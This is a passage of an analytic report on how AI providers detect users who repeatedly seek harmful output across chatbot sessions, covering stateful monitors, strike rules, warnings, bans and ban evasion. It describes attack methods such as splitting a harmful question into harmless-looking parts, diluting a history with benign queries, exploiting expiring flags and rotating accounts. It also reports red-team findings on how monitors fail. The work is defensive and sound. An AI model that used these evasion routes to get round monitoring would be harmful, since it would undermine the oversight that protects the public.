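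CUSUM raises an alarm quickly when the two groups behave very differently. In *SweepSketch* (2026), a design for detecting attacks on computer networks, the suspicious event occurs in 3.45 per cent of benign packets and 90 per cent of attack packets, and two packets in a row with that event trigger an alarm. *SafeDream* (2026) applies CUSUM to the turns of a single chatbot conversation. It uses a graded risk score instead of yes-or-no flags and subtracts the average score for harmless conversations, so the total builds up only when scores stay above that average.

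With either version of the test, an abuser can dilute the evidence with unflagged sessions, 24 of which cancel out one flag at the invented rates. The test also depends on good estimates of p₁ and p₀, which the provider may not have. And none of these scores can count an exchange as evidence of abuse if no filter flagged it. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) describes the case of a man who detonated a vehicle outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025 after asking ChatGPT about explosive targets, the speed of certain ammunition and whether fireworks were legal in Arizona. A filter could easily pass each of those questions, so a scoring rule would have no flags to add up.

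### What three flags prove

On the same invented figures, an account with exactly one flag in ten sessions has about a 0.3 per cent chance of being abusive. An abuser has a 26.8 per cent chance of getting exactly one flag in ten sessions and an ordinary user has a 0.99 per cent chance, so the likelihood ratio is about 27. Bayes' rule multiplies this ratio by the prior odds of abuse, which are 1 to 9,999, to give odds of about 27 to 9,999.

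An abuser has a 20 per cent chance of getting exactly three flags in ten sessions, while an ordinary user's chance is about one in 8 million. Three flags therefore raise the likelihood ratio to about 1.7 million and the chance of abuse to about 99 per cent. On these figures, a provider might feel safe banning every account with three flags.

Suppose also that 1 per cent of users are novelists or security researchers, whose harmless work gets flagged in 5 per cent of sessions. A million accounts would then include 100 abusers, 10,000 novelists and security researchers, and 989,900 ordinary users. The table gives the expected number of accounts in each group after ten sessions.

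| Flags in ten sessions | Abusers | Writers and researchers | Ordinary users | Chance of abuse if writers and researchers did not exist | Chance of abuse with them included |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 | 3,151 | 9,810 | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| 2 | 30 | 746 | 44 | 40% | 4% |
| 3 | 20 | 105 | 0.1 | 99% | 16% |
| 4 | 9 | 10 | under 0.001 | over 99.9% | 48% |
| 5 | 3 | 0.6 | under 0.001 | over 99.9% | 81% |

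Three flags now imply only a 16 per cent chance of abuse. The first calculation treated flags on an innocent account as independent, which made three in a row extremely unlikely. But a crime novelist's flags all have the same cause, the plot of the novel. Once the provider knows that an account belongs to someone who writes about murder, a third flag adds little evidence of abuse.

A provider could easily overlook this problem, because including the writers and researchers raises the false-positive rate for innocent users' sessions only from 0.1 to 0.15 per cent. But the number of innocent accounts with exactly three flags rises almost 900-fold, from about 0.12 to 105 per million. To find the problem, a provider has to measure how false positives are distributed among accounts as well as their overall rate.

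A sequential test that uses the wrong comparison stays unreliable even with more evidence. At the invented rates, a writer's CUSUM score rises by about 0.05 per session on average, so it will typically set off the alarm within a few hundred sessions. Requiring more flags lets abusers through instead. In this example, an account needs seven flags in ten sessions before the chance of abuse reaches 99 per cent, and fewer than one abuser in 1,000 would collect that many.

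A more promising approach is to compare a suspected account with those of innocent people who have similar interests. A flag is only four times as likely in an abuser's session as in a security researcher's, so it should count for far less when the account's other activity looks like security research. Flags of different kinds, or from detectors that make different mistakes, are also better evidence than repeated flags from one classifier on one subject.

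The 16 per cent figure is too low to justify an automatic ban but quite good for choosing which accounts a person should examine. In a million accounts, about 147 would have three or more flags, and 32 of those would be abusive. Reviewers could read all of their histories and separate most of the novelists from the abusers. They would miss the other 68 abusers, including 11 who had no flags.

### From image classifiers to chatbots

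A "stateful" defence is one that remembers earlier requests. The idea came to AI safeguards from work on image recognition. Attackers can make a classifier mislabel a picture by changing it slightly. If they cannot see inside the classifier, they find the right change by submitting many near-identical versions. In *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019) proposed looking for that series of versions instead of trying to recognise each doctored image on its own.

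Chen and colleagues' system stores a compact code for each image an account submits. A neural network produces the codes, giving similar codes to images that look alike. For each new image, the system calculates the average distance between its code and the nearest codes in the account's history, and raises an alarm if that distance is too small. The provider then cancels the account. Chen and colleagues measured success by the number of accounts an attacker would have to open, assuming that each one costs something.

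Chen and colleagues set the threshold so that 0.1 per cent of ordinary images from a standard collection would raise an alarm. If false alarms were independent, someone who submitted 1,000 harmless images would have a 63 per cent chance of raising at least one, which is far too high for cancelling accounts automatically. They acknowledged that a real service might need a lower false alarm rate. Their method also cannot catch attackers who prepare an image on their own computers and submit it once.

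Rewording a request to a chatbot resembles this kind of attack, because the versions stay close together. Splitting a harmful task into parts is harder to detect, since the parts may have little in common. Brown and colleagues built a test for this problem from 50 multiple-choice biology questions that safety-trained models refused and weak models got wrong. GPT-5 answered 1.3 per cent of them correctly when asked directly, compared with 50.6 per cent when a weak model split each question into harmless-looking parts and assembled the replies.

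The measure of detection was AUC, the probability that a detector scores a random harmful item above a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Given one prompt at a time, the Llama Guard 3 safety classifier scored 0.71 on jailbreaks but only 0.60 on the parts of split questions. Further training on examples of the same attacks raised the scores to 0.89 and 0.76, respectively.

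Brown and colleagues then let the detector use each user's earlier prompts. A rolling window of the latest prompts, fewer than 100, failed when the attacker mixed in many harmless questions, because these pushed the harmful ones out. Keeping the 30 most suspicious prompts from a history of up to 400 worked better. This raised AUC on split questions from 0.71 to 0.86 for the general-purpose model Llama 3 70B, but only from 0.76 to 0.79 for the retrained Llama Guard. Reasoning about a pattern of prompts seems to need a stronger model than scoring them one at a time. Mixing in harmless questions still increased false positives for every detector.

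A model can detect attacks spread across sessions better from selected fragments of the history than from the full log. Azarafrooz (2026), in *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents*, compared three ways of giving a history to a Claude model: one session at a time, the full log in order, or a buffer of the 50 most telling fragments. The tests covered 26 types of attack. When the attacks were rewritten to be visible only across sessions, the single-session and full-log versions both lost roughly half of their recall, the share of attacks they caught. The full log fitted easily within the amount of text the model could read, so the model missed the connection even though it had the evidence. The buffer did best on both the original and the rewritten attacks. Each set had only 54 scenarios, including harmless ones, so the broad pattern is more reliable than any exact ranking.

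A buffer of suspicious messages can fill up with copies of a single message. *Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) proposes recording what a user has obtained instead of what the user has asked for. Experts first break each known attack into the components it requires. A model then reads the chatbot's answers in each session and marks which components they supplied. The system combines these components into one inventory per user and flags the user when the inventory covers a set fraction of any attack. Repeated requests don't add to the inventory, and components stay in it even if other sessions are harmless.

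They tested three detectors on 336 scenarios, drawn from real ChatGPT conversations and simulated attacks:

| Detector | Share of attacks caught | Share of its flags that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| One session at a time | 44.6% | 96.2% |
| The 20 most suspicious messages across sessions | 72.0% | 94.5% |
| Inventory of components | 75.0% | about 95% |

The large gap is between the detector with no memory and the other two, the buffer and the inventory. The inventory's lead over the buffer is only about five attacks, if half the scenarios were attacks. When the history contained 25 copies of one session, the inventory caught 66 per cent of attacks and the buffer 43 per cent, but with 15 copies the buffer caught 71 per cent and the inventory 62 per cent.

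Isak and Dressman point out that the inventory can be used to detect only attacks that an expert has already broken down into components. Components also stay in the inventory permanently, however innocent the user's other activity, so a security teacher who uses a chatbot for years could accumulate most of the components of an attack one lesson at a time.

Monitoring can also extend beyond a single account. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues' *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026) describes a system that groups similar requests from different users as they arrive and sends suspicious groups to a second model for review. The system added almost no delay to about 99 per cent of requests. With 100 harmless conversations for every attacking one, it caught 65.8 per cent of simulated cyberattack campaigns and wrongly refused something in 1.47 per cent of harmless conversations.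 The best ordinary monitor caught 55 per cent at the same error rate.

Six red-teamers who could see inside the system then spent two months attacking it, using 1,159 user identities. They exposed two faults. Changes in vocabulary could split one attack across several groups, and ambiguous old examples stayed in memory too long and caused false positives. The researchers revised the design to address both. They also found that the system caught ordinary jailbreaks, which they had not designed it to do, because the red-teamers reused variants of the same approach across sessions. The chance of a flag kept rising as related activity built up across sessions, but within one conversation it rose early and then levelled off.

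### When to raise a flag

Monitors that read a conversation as it unfolds supply much of the evidence for an account's score, so their errors affect the score. In 2025, Yueh-Han Chen and colleagues proposed a lightweight sequential monitor that reassesses the whole conversation after each new message. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) took 582 harmful and 583 harmless tasks from that team's dataset, each split across several messages, and had a model write the replies of an AI agent carrying them out. They tested 17 monitor configurations on these and other conversations. On the split tasks, a monitor that saw only the current message had an AUC of 0.90, and one that saw everything so far had an AUC of 0.96.

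Monitors that ranked cases well often raised their first flag at the wrong time. Pramod and colleagues checked whether that flag fell between the agent's first harmful commitment and the completion of the harmful goal. It did so in only 17 per cent of harmful cases for the monitor with the full conversation, and in about 50 per cent for the best configuration. Most of the badly timed flags came too early, often at preparatory steps that did no harm themselves. An early flag may be useful if it leads to closer observation, but if it feeds directly into an account's score, the score will also rise for people who take the same steps for innocent reasons.

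In one set of conversations, the agent declined at the first harmful step. Monitors told to judge the agent's actions still flagged 28 to 48 per cent of these conversations with most of the models tested. Pramod and colleagues count such flags as false positives because the agent did nothing harmful. But many of them would be useful to a provider looking for sustained manipulation, which wants to count refused attempts. If the provider also records whether the model complied, it can use the same flag to detect harmful actions by the agent and to count attempts by the user.

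### Laboratory tests and live traffic

Most of these studies allow far too many false positives for a reliable account-level score. Pramod and colleagues let their monitors flag up to 10 per cent of harmless conversations. At that rate, 7 per cent of innocent accounts would have three or more flags after ten sessions, even if the errors were independent. The 2026 study by Brown and colleagues had a much lower rate of 1.47 per cent, but an innocent user would still have about a 77 per cent chance of at least one wrongful refusal in 100 conversations.

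Test sets also contain a far higher proportion of abuse than a large service is likely to see. If half of the *Magnet* scenarios were attacks, the published figures imply that the inventory wrongly flagged about 3.6 per cent of the harmless ones, and that about 95 in 100 of its flags were correct. If 1 account in 10,000 were abusive, as at the invented provider, only about 1 in 480 of the same detector's flags would be correct.

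The harmless material also differs from real use, sometimes in ways that make detection harder. In the 2025 study by Brown and colleagues, the supposedly innocent users asked questions derived from a test of hazardous knowledge, so they were much harder to tell from attackers than people who want recipes or help with homework. Pramod and colleagues used one model to write all the agent's replies and simulate its tools, and other models to judge where the harm began. Even real messages can be unrepresentative. The arena in the study of 1.5 million messages attracts a lot of sexual role-play and jailbreaking, so its 4.96 per cent flag rate can't be used to estimate the rate for an office assistant.

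Simulated attackers are often less adaptable than real ones. Isak and Dressman assumed that the attacker keeps one user ID and does not react to the detector. Brown and colleagues' 2025 study also assumed a stable identity, although its attackers could mix in harmless questions to avoid detection. When researchers let attackers adapt, as in that study and the two-month red-team exercise, they found weaknesses that fixed tests would have missed.

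These differences matter less when a study compares two detectors on the same data. Separate teams using different attacks found that detectors with some form of memory across sessions caught more than detectors that judged each session alone, so that result is fairly dependable. The size of the gain on a live service is much less certain. Azarafrooz warns against using his benchmark to estimate detection rates in production traffic. A provider would need to measure those rates on its own accounts and have reviewers check a sample of the unflagged ones for abusers its filters missed.

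## Warnings, limits, suspensions and bans

When monitoring suggests that a user keeps trying to obtain forbidden output, the provider's possible responses range from refusing the next request to permanently closing the account. Mild responses do little harm to the many innocent people whose accounts collect flags, but they leave a determined user free to carry on. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* lists five measures besides blocking an answer: warning users, slowing their access ("throttling"), limiting it, suspending it and ending it. Providers can ban a user without trying milder measures first.

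### Refusals

One suspicious request is enough to trigger a refusal. The model declines or a filter cuts the answer off, but the user can send another message immediately, so a persistent user is delayed by only a few seconds. Refusals can hinder legitimate users more, because rewording does not help when a filter reacts to the subject itself. People whose work regularly triggers Anthropic's cybersecurity or life sciences safeguards can apply for adjusted versions of those safeguards.

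Under Anthropic's policy, a block does not by itself mean that the user has broken a rule. The company deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless, so counting every block as a strike would probably penalise some users for harmless requests.

Some refusals don't depend on who is asking. On 30 October 2026, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would give less detail about past mass attacks, including the weapons used and how the attackers obtained them. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) reported that these limits apply whatever the user's age or reason for asking. Lying about the reason therefore doesn't help a user get more detail, but the limits also affect people with legitimate reasons, such as historians of terrorism.

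### Ending the conversation

In August 2025, Anthropic gave two Claude models, Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, the ability to end conversations in its consumer apps. Claude is supposed to do this only as a last resort, after several attempts to redirect the user have failed, or when the user asks it to. It should not end a conversation if someone may be at imminent risk of harming themselves or others. The user sees a notice that Claude has ended the chat and cannot send more messages in it.

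Anthropic developed the conversation-ending feature mainly because it is unsure whether its models have interests that deserve moral consideration. In tests before release, Opus 4 tended to end harmful conversations when it could, mostly after users persisted with harmful requests or abuse despite repeated refusals. The usual trigger therefore resembles sustained manipulation within one session, even though Anthropic built the feature for a different purpose.

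Ending a chat does little to stop a persistent user, who can immediately open a new one. Anthropic also lets users edit earlier messages in an ended conversation and continue from there, so that they don't lose a long piece of work. Someone who has been escalating gradually can use this option to go back a few steps and try again. Ending a chat also does little harm to legitimate users, because they have the same options.

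Claude may not end conversations often. A reporter for The Decoder tried to provoke Opus 4 and 4.1 into ending a chat, but the model continued the chat. One reporter's attempt is weak evidence, and *Anthropic Bans Cruelty to Claude, Still Won't Say What It Protects* (Goa, 2026) reports that Anthropic had published no figures on how often Claude ends conversations.

OpenAI also plans to have ChatGPT end chats in which a user seems fixated on violence or on seriously harming another person. It is working on this with experts in mental health and violence prevention. Ending a chat removes the provider's chance to calm the user or suggest help, which may be why Anthropic does not end chats in cases of imminent risk.

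### Anthropic's rule against cruelty

Anthropic also relies mainly on ending conversations to enforce a newer rule that does not concern harmful output. On 8 October 2026, the company announced a prohibition on "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" toward its models, which took effect on 12 November. CBS News' *Anthropic bars "abusive or cruel" behavior toward its Claude AI model* reported that the rule is meant only for extreme cases in which users are repeatedly cruel for no discernible purpose. Ordinary frustration, pushback, dark fiction and model testing are exempt. Tech Times UK's *Anthropic Says You Can't Be Cruel to Claude Anymore* (2026) noted that the announcement gave no precise threshold.

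Some headlines, such as *AI Giant Bans Users Who Bully Its Chatbot* (Kimmins, 2026), went further than Anthropic's rule by reporting bans on users. The article under that headline named ending conversations as the main enforcement tool. The rule prohibits a kind of behaviour, and Sood (2026), in *Anthropic is cracking down on people who bully Claude*, pointed out that it does not explicitly mention banning the people responsible. Account bans are still possible because the policy's general enforcement clause covers every rule. Tech Times UK, citing The Verge, reported that Anthropic had not confirmed whether it would use them against repeat offenders.

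The same policy separately prohibits jailbreaking without Anthropic's permission. That rule fits better when a user bullies the model to make it comply. Adding flags for cruelty to an account's score for sustained manipulation would be a mistake, because they are poor evidence that the user is seeking dangerous information.

### Warnings

Providers use warnings to notify users of a possible violation without restricting their access. OpenAI describes its warnings as a chance to review and adjust usage, and says that continued violations may lead to restrictions or permanent deactivation. Its examples of violations include automated spam, misuse of API keys and abnormal patterns of use. It advises recipients to screen requests with its moderation tool, which would let a business identify the end user responsible.

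In June 2024, Anthropic's *Usage Policy* mentioned only throttling, suspension and termination, but by February 2025 the company's transparency page listed warnings among its enforcement actions.

A change in wording could matter more to users. In 2024 Anthropic reserved the right to act if it learned that someone had violated the policy, but it can now act if it suspects that someone may have. Suspicion is a reasonable basis for a warning, which does little harm to an innocent user beyond causing some worry, but it is a much weaker basis for a ban.

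A warning raises the expected penalty for a persistent user who carries on, but it also shows the user that the provider detected something, which may prompt a change of method.

Good evidence is lacking on whether warnings change chatbot users' behaviour. Counting how many warned users get no further flags would be misleading. Suppose the invented provider from the previous section warned every account with exactly one flag in ten sessions. Most of those accounts would belong to ordinary users with one false positive, who would be unlikely to get another soon. About 89 per cent of the warned accounts would have no flags in their next ten sessions even if the warnings had no effect.

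A provider could better measure the effect of warnings by randomly choosing which borderline accounts to warn and comparing them with the rest. Even then, fewer flags among warned accounts might mean that users had stopped trying, learned to avoid the filter or moved to another account. Reviewers would have to read a sample of unflagged conversations to tell these apart.

### Slower service, weaker models and stricter filters

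Throttling limits how many attempts a user can make in a given time. If each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of success, a user needs about 300 attempts for a 95 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. At the pace of Anthropic's red-teamers, that would take less than three hours. With a limit of 20 messages a day, it would take 15 days, during which the provider could review the account or repair the weakness.

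The same rate limit would barely affect someone who asks for a few recipes a week but would shut down a business that sends thousands of requests a day through an API. Users may also mistake throttling for an ordinary usage limit, in which case it slows them down without deterring them.

A provider can also remove only one function, as Microsoft's healthcare agent service does when it blocks generated answers. In its 2024 report under the European Union's Digital Services Act, OpenAI listed stopping a user from sharing ChatGPT conversations by link as a possible measure. Blocking link sharing limits the spread of harmful text but does not stop the user from generating it.

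Other measures, such as Fable 5's switch to a weaker model and Astra's stricter refusals for higher-risk accounts, change the answers users get. Under the changes OpenAI announced in October, warning signs of violence in a user's recent chats also make ChatGPT more conservative with information that could be misused. Bot Mutiny reported that OpenAI was working to apply these stricter limits to users it predicts are under 18, even if their chats contain no such signs.

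These measures suit uncertain cases. Someone who repeatedly seeks harmful output keeps their account but gets less from it, and has less reason to open another than a banned user would. A legitimate user can still work on other subjects. However, a toxicologist who gets vaguer answers without being told why may not realise there is a restriction to appeal against, and could rely on a poor answer, believing it to be the model's best.

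### Suspensions

OpenAI uses a short suspension in its response to people who seek child sexual abuse material. OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*, published on 16 November 2026, announced measures to interrupt such behaviour and direct people to help. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) described the sequence:

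1. A warning interrupts the attempt, explains the consequences and points the user to help.
2. OpenAI removes the flagged conversation and pauses the user's access to ChatGPT for 24 hours, but keeps specialist support available.
3. Repeated violations may lead to longer restrictions and ultimately to closure of the account or a report to the authorities.

OpenAI consulted specialists in preventing abuse, including the Lucy Faithfull Foundation, a British charity. The approach assumes that some people will stop if someone confronts them early and offers help. The consultation makes this approach more credible, but it doesn't show whether it works on ChatGPT users.

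The first response is milder than the one for uploading abuse images, which OpenAI's 2024 report listed among the egregious violations that could lead to termination. The difference is understandable, because a person who uploads such images already has them, while a text request may be ambiguous. A social worker or an abuse survivor could trigger a warning by mistake and would then lose a conversation and a day's access.

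Better detection reduces that risk. On the same day, OpenAI released an image classifier that it estimated would flag 48 per cent fewer user uploads than its existing tool while finding roughly the same number of abusive images. Each flag would be about twice as likely to be correct. At invideo AI, a company that tested the classifier early, one flagged case in four led to a ban. The rest may have included false positives or cases that deserved a lesser penalty. Automatically banning every flagged user would have led to about four times as many bans.

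A 24-hour suspension mostly delays a user who intends to continue. It also gives the provider time to review the account's history while the user cannot add to it.

### Bans and the written policies

A ban ends access through the account, usually permanently. Legitimate users who are banned can lose their saved conversations and the use of any software that depends on the service. How much a ban hinders a persistent user depends on how easily they can return under another name, which the next section covers.

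Under its *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, Google may respond to repeated violations by restricting the user's access to its generative AI products, their Google account or both. Many people use that account for email, documents and photographs, so the risk of losing it could deter someone who would not mind losing a chatbot. However, losing the account also makes a mistaken ban much worse.

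The written policies of four companies differ in the evidence they require and in how they treat repetition.

| Provider | Basis for action | Measures | Role of repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Severity of the violation and the user's record | Warning, restrictions, loss of link sharing, suspension, termination | Continued violations after a warning may bring restrictions or deactivation |
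| Anthropic | Suspicion of a violation | Warning, throttling, limits, suspension, termination | No set number of violations |
| Google | Confirmed violation | Notice in the product or by email, restrictions on AI products or the Google account | Repeated violations may bring restrictions |
| Microsoft (Azure) | Abusive behaviour that reaches a threshold | Notice to the business customer, then action | Recurring jailbreak attempts count as a sign of intent |

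Google sets the clearest condition, because it ties its notices to confirmed violations. Anthropic keeps the most discretion. Its wording would allow it to ban an account on suspicion, although it may require more evidence in practice. Microsoft deals first with the business that holds the Azure account, so an end user may not hear about a notice unless that business passes it on.

The companies also decide for themselves what counts as "continued" or "repeated" violations. The threshold could be two violations or twenty, and it may depend on how severe they are. China, by contrast, has legal rules on acting against repeat offenders.

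### What a three-strike rule achieves

A strike rule replaces some of this discretion with a fixed threshold. Suppose a provider bans an account at its third flag. Each attempt succeeds unnoticed with probability p, is flagged with probability f, and otherwise fails without a flag. Unflagged failures add no strikes or successes, so the calculation needs only the other attempts, and a share f/(f + p) of those are flagged.

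The user reaches the third flag without an unnoticed success only if the first three of these attempts all produce flags. The chance of at least one success before the third flag is therefore:

1 − (f/(f + p))³

If p is 1 per cent and f is 50 per cent, this comes to about 6 per cent. The rule works because it ends the series after an average of six attempts.

It becomes much weaker if the filters miss more attempts. The table keeps p at 1 per cent.

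| Chance that an attempt is flagged (f) | Average number of attempts to the third flag | Chance of success before the third flag |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6 | 6% |
| 10% | 30 | 25% |
| 5% | 60 | 42% |
| 1% | 300 | 88% |

A provider could therefore have a strict rule that rarely stops anyone. This is most likely with splitting, where f may be close to zero.

When the success rate p is much smaller than the detection rate f, the result is roughly 3p/f, so halving p helps about as much as doubling f. A provider may improve both by moving an account to a stricter filter after its first flag.

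The formula probably overstates how well the rule works. It treats attempts as independent, but users learn from failures, so p may rise as they go. It also counts every flagged attempt as a failure for the user, but if a reviewer or an offline classifier raises the flag a day later, the user may already have the answer.

Slow enforcement gives users more chances to obtain harmful output. If a ban takes effect an hour after the third flag, a user who keeps to the red-teamers' pace can send another 114 queries in that time. If each query has a 1 per cent chance of success, the chance of at least one success in that hour is 68 per cent. A provider can avoid this by suspending the account automatically while a person reviews it, but this interrupts more innocent users.

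Lowering the limit to one flag would cut the chance of success from 6 to 2 per cent in the first example, but it would also ban many more people by mistake. Even a limit of three would ban some honest users if flags never expire. At the invented rates in the previous section, an abuser would reach a third flag after 15 sessions on average, a crime novelist after 60 and an ordinary user after 3,000. A novelist who used the chatbot once a day would typically be banned after about two months.

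### Whether to publish the limit

Flags that expire would protect the novelist, but they would also help a persistent user who knows the limit. Suppose a provider announces that it bans accounts with three flags in 30 days. A user who can tell which attempts have been flagged could stop after the second flag, wait for both to expire and start again. With p at 1 per cent and f at 50 per cent, each round would give about a 4 per cent chance of success. Over a year of monthly rounds, the chance of at least one success would be about 38 per cent, and the account would still be open. A user who didn't know the limit and carried on to the third flag would have a 6 per cent chance of success before being banned.

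Publishing the limit can also reduce abuse. If flags never expired, a user who wanted to keep the account would have to stop trying to obtain harmful output after the second flag, and would have only a 4 per cent chance of having succeeded by then. Honest users also benefit, because they can change how they work or contact the provider before they lose access.

A provider can keep some of both advantages by publishing the possible penalties and warning users individually, without disclosing the exact count or time limit. For example, OpenAI explains the consequences of further violations when it warns users about child sexual abuse material. Users can still estimate when a ban comes by comparing experiences or risking a few accounts. A published allowance is also unsuitable for severe violations, because nobody should expect two attempts at obtaining instructions for a biological weapon without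 penalty.

### Counts of banned accounts

Anthropic (2026) reported 11.4 million bans for the first half of 2026, almost eight times the 1.45 million it had reported for the previous six months. It had reported 690,000 for the first half of 2025 and 1.1 million for the second half of 2024.

The figures are not a consistent series because the two earlier reports described enforcement of the Usage Policy alone, while the two later ones also covered Anthropic's terms of service and its rules on which countries can use Claude. This change cannot explain the eightfold rise in 2026, because the reports before and after the rise both used the broader description. The rise could reflect more users, more automatically created accounts, stricter enforcement of the country rules or better detection, but Anthropic does not break the figures down by reason.

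It is therefore impossible to tell how many of the 11.4 million accounts belonged to people who repeatedly sought harmful output. Somebody who used a program to open 10,000 accounts could add 10,000 to the total without attempting a jailbreak, while an attacker who lost one account after months of attempts would add only one.

The number of bans can rise because a provider catches a larger share of abusers, attracts more of them, or makes more mistakes, so a rising count does not mean that safeguards are working better. Anthropic overturned 42,000 bans on appeal in the first half of 2026, but many wrongly banned users may never have appealed. Anthropic's ban count also omits abusers it never detected and users who stopped after a warning.

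Providers' figures would be more useful if providers separated bans by reason, estimated how many people were behind the accounts and reported how many flags or warnings came before each ban. Providers could also include results from human checks on random samples of banned and active accounts. OpenAI plans to publish a Community Safety Report in 2027, according to *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026). That report could supply some of this information for ChatGPT.

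## Returning users, multiple accounts and stolen access

A banned user can return through a new, borrowed or stolen account, which is called ban evasion. In the previous section's strike-rule example, each attempt had a 1 per cent chance of success, and the user had about a 6 per cent chance of succeeding before being banned at the third flag. If the user moves to another account after every ban, the chance of at least one success across n accounts is 1 − (1 − 0.058)ⁿ, which is about 95 per cent for 50 accounts.

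Each account lasts six attempts on average, so 50 accounts allow about 300 attempts. After 300 attempts, the user has a 95 per cent chance of success, the same as if they had never faced a ban. The strike rule only makes this user obtain 50 accounts, and a stricter limit makes them obtain more.

| Accounts available | Chance of success if the provider bans at the first flag | Chance of success if it bans at the third flag |
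|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 6% |
| 10 | 18% | 45% |
| 50 | 63% | 95% |
| 150 | 95% | over 99.9% |

Banning an account at its first flag triples the number of accounts a user seeking harmful output needs for a 95 per cent chance of getting it, but an honest user who is wrongly flagged usually loses their only account.

Some operations use thousands of accounts. Anthropic found a pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts that it attributed to operators affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba, and The News International's *ChatGPT under attack?* (2026) reported that OpenAI had linked more than 15,000 accounts to one campaign. Both groups of accounts were meant for copying the models by distillation, which means training another model on their answers, so they are weak evidence of how many accounts people use to seek harmful output, but they show that accounts are available in bulk. Anthropic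 also found one person in Bangladesh rotating through 29 accounts to mass-produce fake political news. Somebody acting alone may need only one more account. The attacker in the 2026 shooting at Tumbler Ridge, Canada, had a second ChatGPT account after OpenAI banned the first.

Many people can also share one account. Anthropic investigated a reseller's account that carried tens of thousands of messages from more than a dozen unrelated customers within days. A risk score for such an account combines the conduct of everyone using it, and a ban cuts them all off without identifying any of them.

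### Making new accounts harder to get

In the strike-rule example, a user needs about 17 accounts on average to get one success, which would cost about $17 at $1 per account or about $350 at $20. Doubling the price of an account therefore raises the user's expected cost about as much as halving the success rate of each attempt, while most honest users pay that price only once.

Phone checks add little to an organised group's costs. Anthropic blocks access from Iran, but people working for three Iranian state propaganda bodies registered with foreign phone numbers and hid their location with VPNs, services that route traffic through another country. They revealed who they were by repeatedly naming their employers and roles in conversations with Claude. Payment checks have similar limits. The Alibaba-linked pool used virtual payment cards and disposable email addresses, and other networks used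 stolen cards.

Identity documents are harder to replace. In April 2025, OpenAI began asking organisations that use its API to verify themselves with a government ID to use some of its most advanced models. Each ID could verify only one organisation every 90 days. But criminals can use other people's documents. Anthropic described a Russian-speaking group that got automated sign-ups through identity checks at online exchanges and marketplaces and saved the verified accounts for later. AI providers that rely on similar checks could have the same weakness.

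Asking every user for an ID would also deter honest people who have no suitable document or do not want to hand it over. Anthropic can ask for one when it detects suspicious activity, such as unauthorised resale or use from a country it does not serve, and it bans accounts that fail the check. This spares most users the check, but it works only if the provider notices the activity first.

A provider can compare accounts' internet addresses, devices, payment details and creation dates without asking users to do anything. Anthropic traced logins on the reseller's account to proxies (relay servers) that a banned "account farm" had also used. A shared address is weak evidence on its own, because students on a university network or customers of one VPN can share an address without knowing one another.

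Patterns of use can be harder to disguise. The Bangladeshi operator's software always requested headlines and stories in batches of the same size. Anthropic expected the operator to come back after the bans and built detection around such habits. When OpenAI banned a scam network in Cambodia, it also blocked new registrations to try to stop people from coming back, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT to lure in victims* (2026).

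Finding all of a user's accounts at once is worth much more than closing them one by one. Let s be the chance of success on one account, and r the chance that a ban leads the provider to the user's whole set of accounts and shuts the user out for good. With an unlimited supply of accounts, the user's chance of ever succeeding is

s / (s + (1 − s)r)

If r is zero, the user eventually succeeds. With s at 5.8 per cent, an r of 20 per cent cuts the user's chance of eventually succeeding to about 24 per cent, and an r of 50 per cent cuts it to about 11 per cent.

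It is hard for a provider to be sure it has found every linked account. When Anthropic banned the first Alibaba-linked pool of accounts, the operators quickly moved their traffic to a second one. Anthropic now tries to attribute suspicious accounts to an organisation so that it can act against all of them together. A mistake does more harm when the group is larger, because one wrong link can get many innocent people banned.

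### Access for vetted users

Providers can also assume that banned users will get new accounts, and therefore withhold the most dangerous capabilities from ordinary accounts. Users must first prove who they are and, in some schemes, why they need those capabilities. Cybersecurity was an early use of this approach, because defenders need to find and test the same weaknesses that attackers exploit.

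OpenAI's scheme began as Trusted Access for Cyber. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described it in April as a shift from restricting what models can do to verifying who uses them. OpenAI planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams, and offered them GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model that refused fewer security requests. In May, OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) announced a limited preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber. OpenAI now calls the scheme Daybreak Access and divides it into Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red tiers.

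Individual applicants for OpenAI's trusted cyber access go through a government ID check and customer checks like those banks use. Since 1 September 2026 they have also had to log in with a hardware-backed passkey, a credential tied to a physical device, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. Members who don't comply can still use ChatGPT but lose the extra access. The passkey helps prevent a thief from taking over an account that an honest person has verified, which identity checks alone don't do.

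Anthropic started with a much smaller group. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reported that in June 2026 the company was adding 150 organisations to those allowed to use its Mythos model, for a total of about 200. The new organisations came from 15 countries and included power, healthcare and communications companies. Anthropic has since opened applications more widely. SecurityWeek reported that Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program already gave approved organisations reduced safeguards on the Opus and Sonnet models, and that Mythos-class access was to follow. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* says that vetted organisations can get the latest version through the company's verification programmes.

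Approval for trusted access mostly changes the safeguards around a model. Liu's *Anthropic Trusted Access For Claude Mythos 5.1 & Fable 5.1*, an applicant's account of the process, describes Mythos and Fable as identical except that Mythos has more permissive safeguards for vetted users. A provider can therefore filter ordinary accounts more strictly without blocking every specialist. Vetted users also have more to lose from a ban, since they cannot replace a verified identity as easily as an email address.

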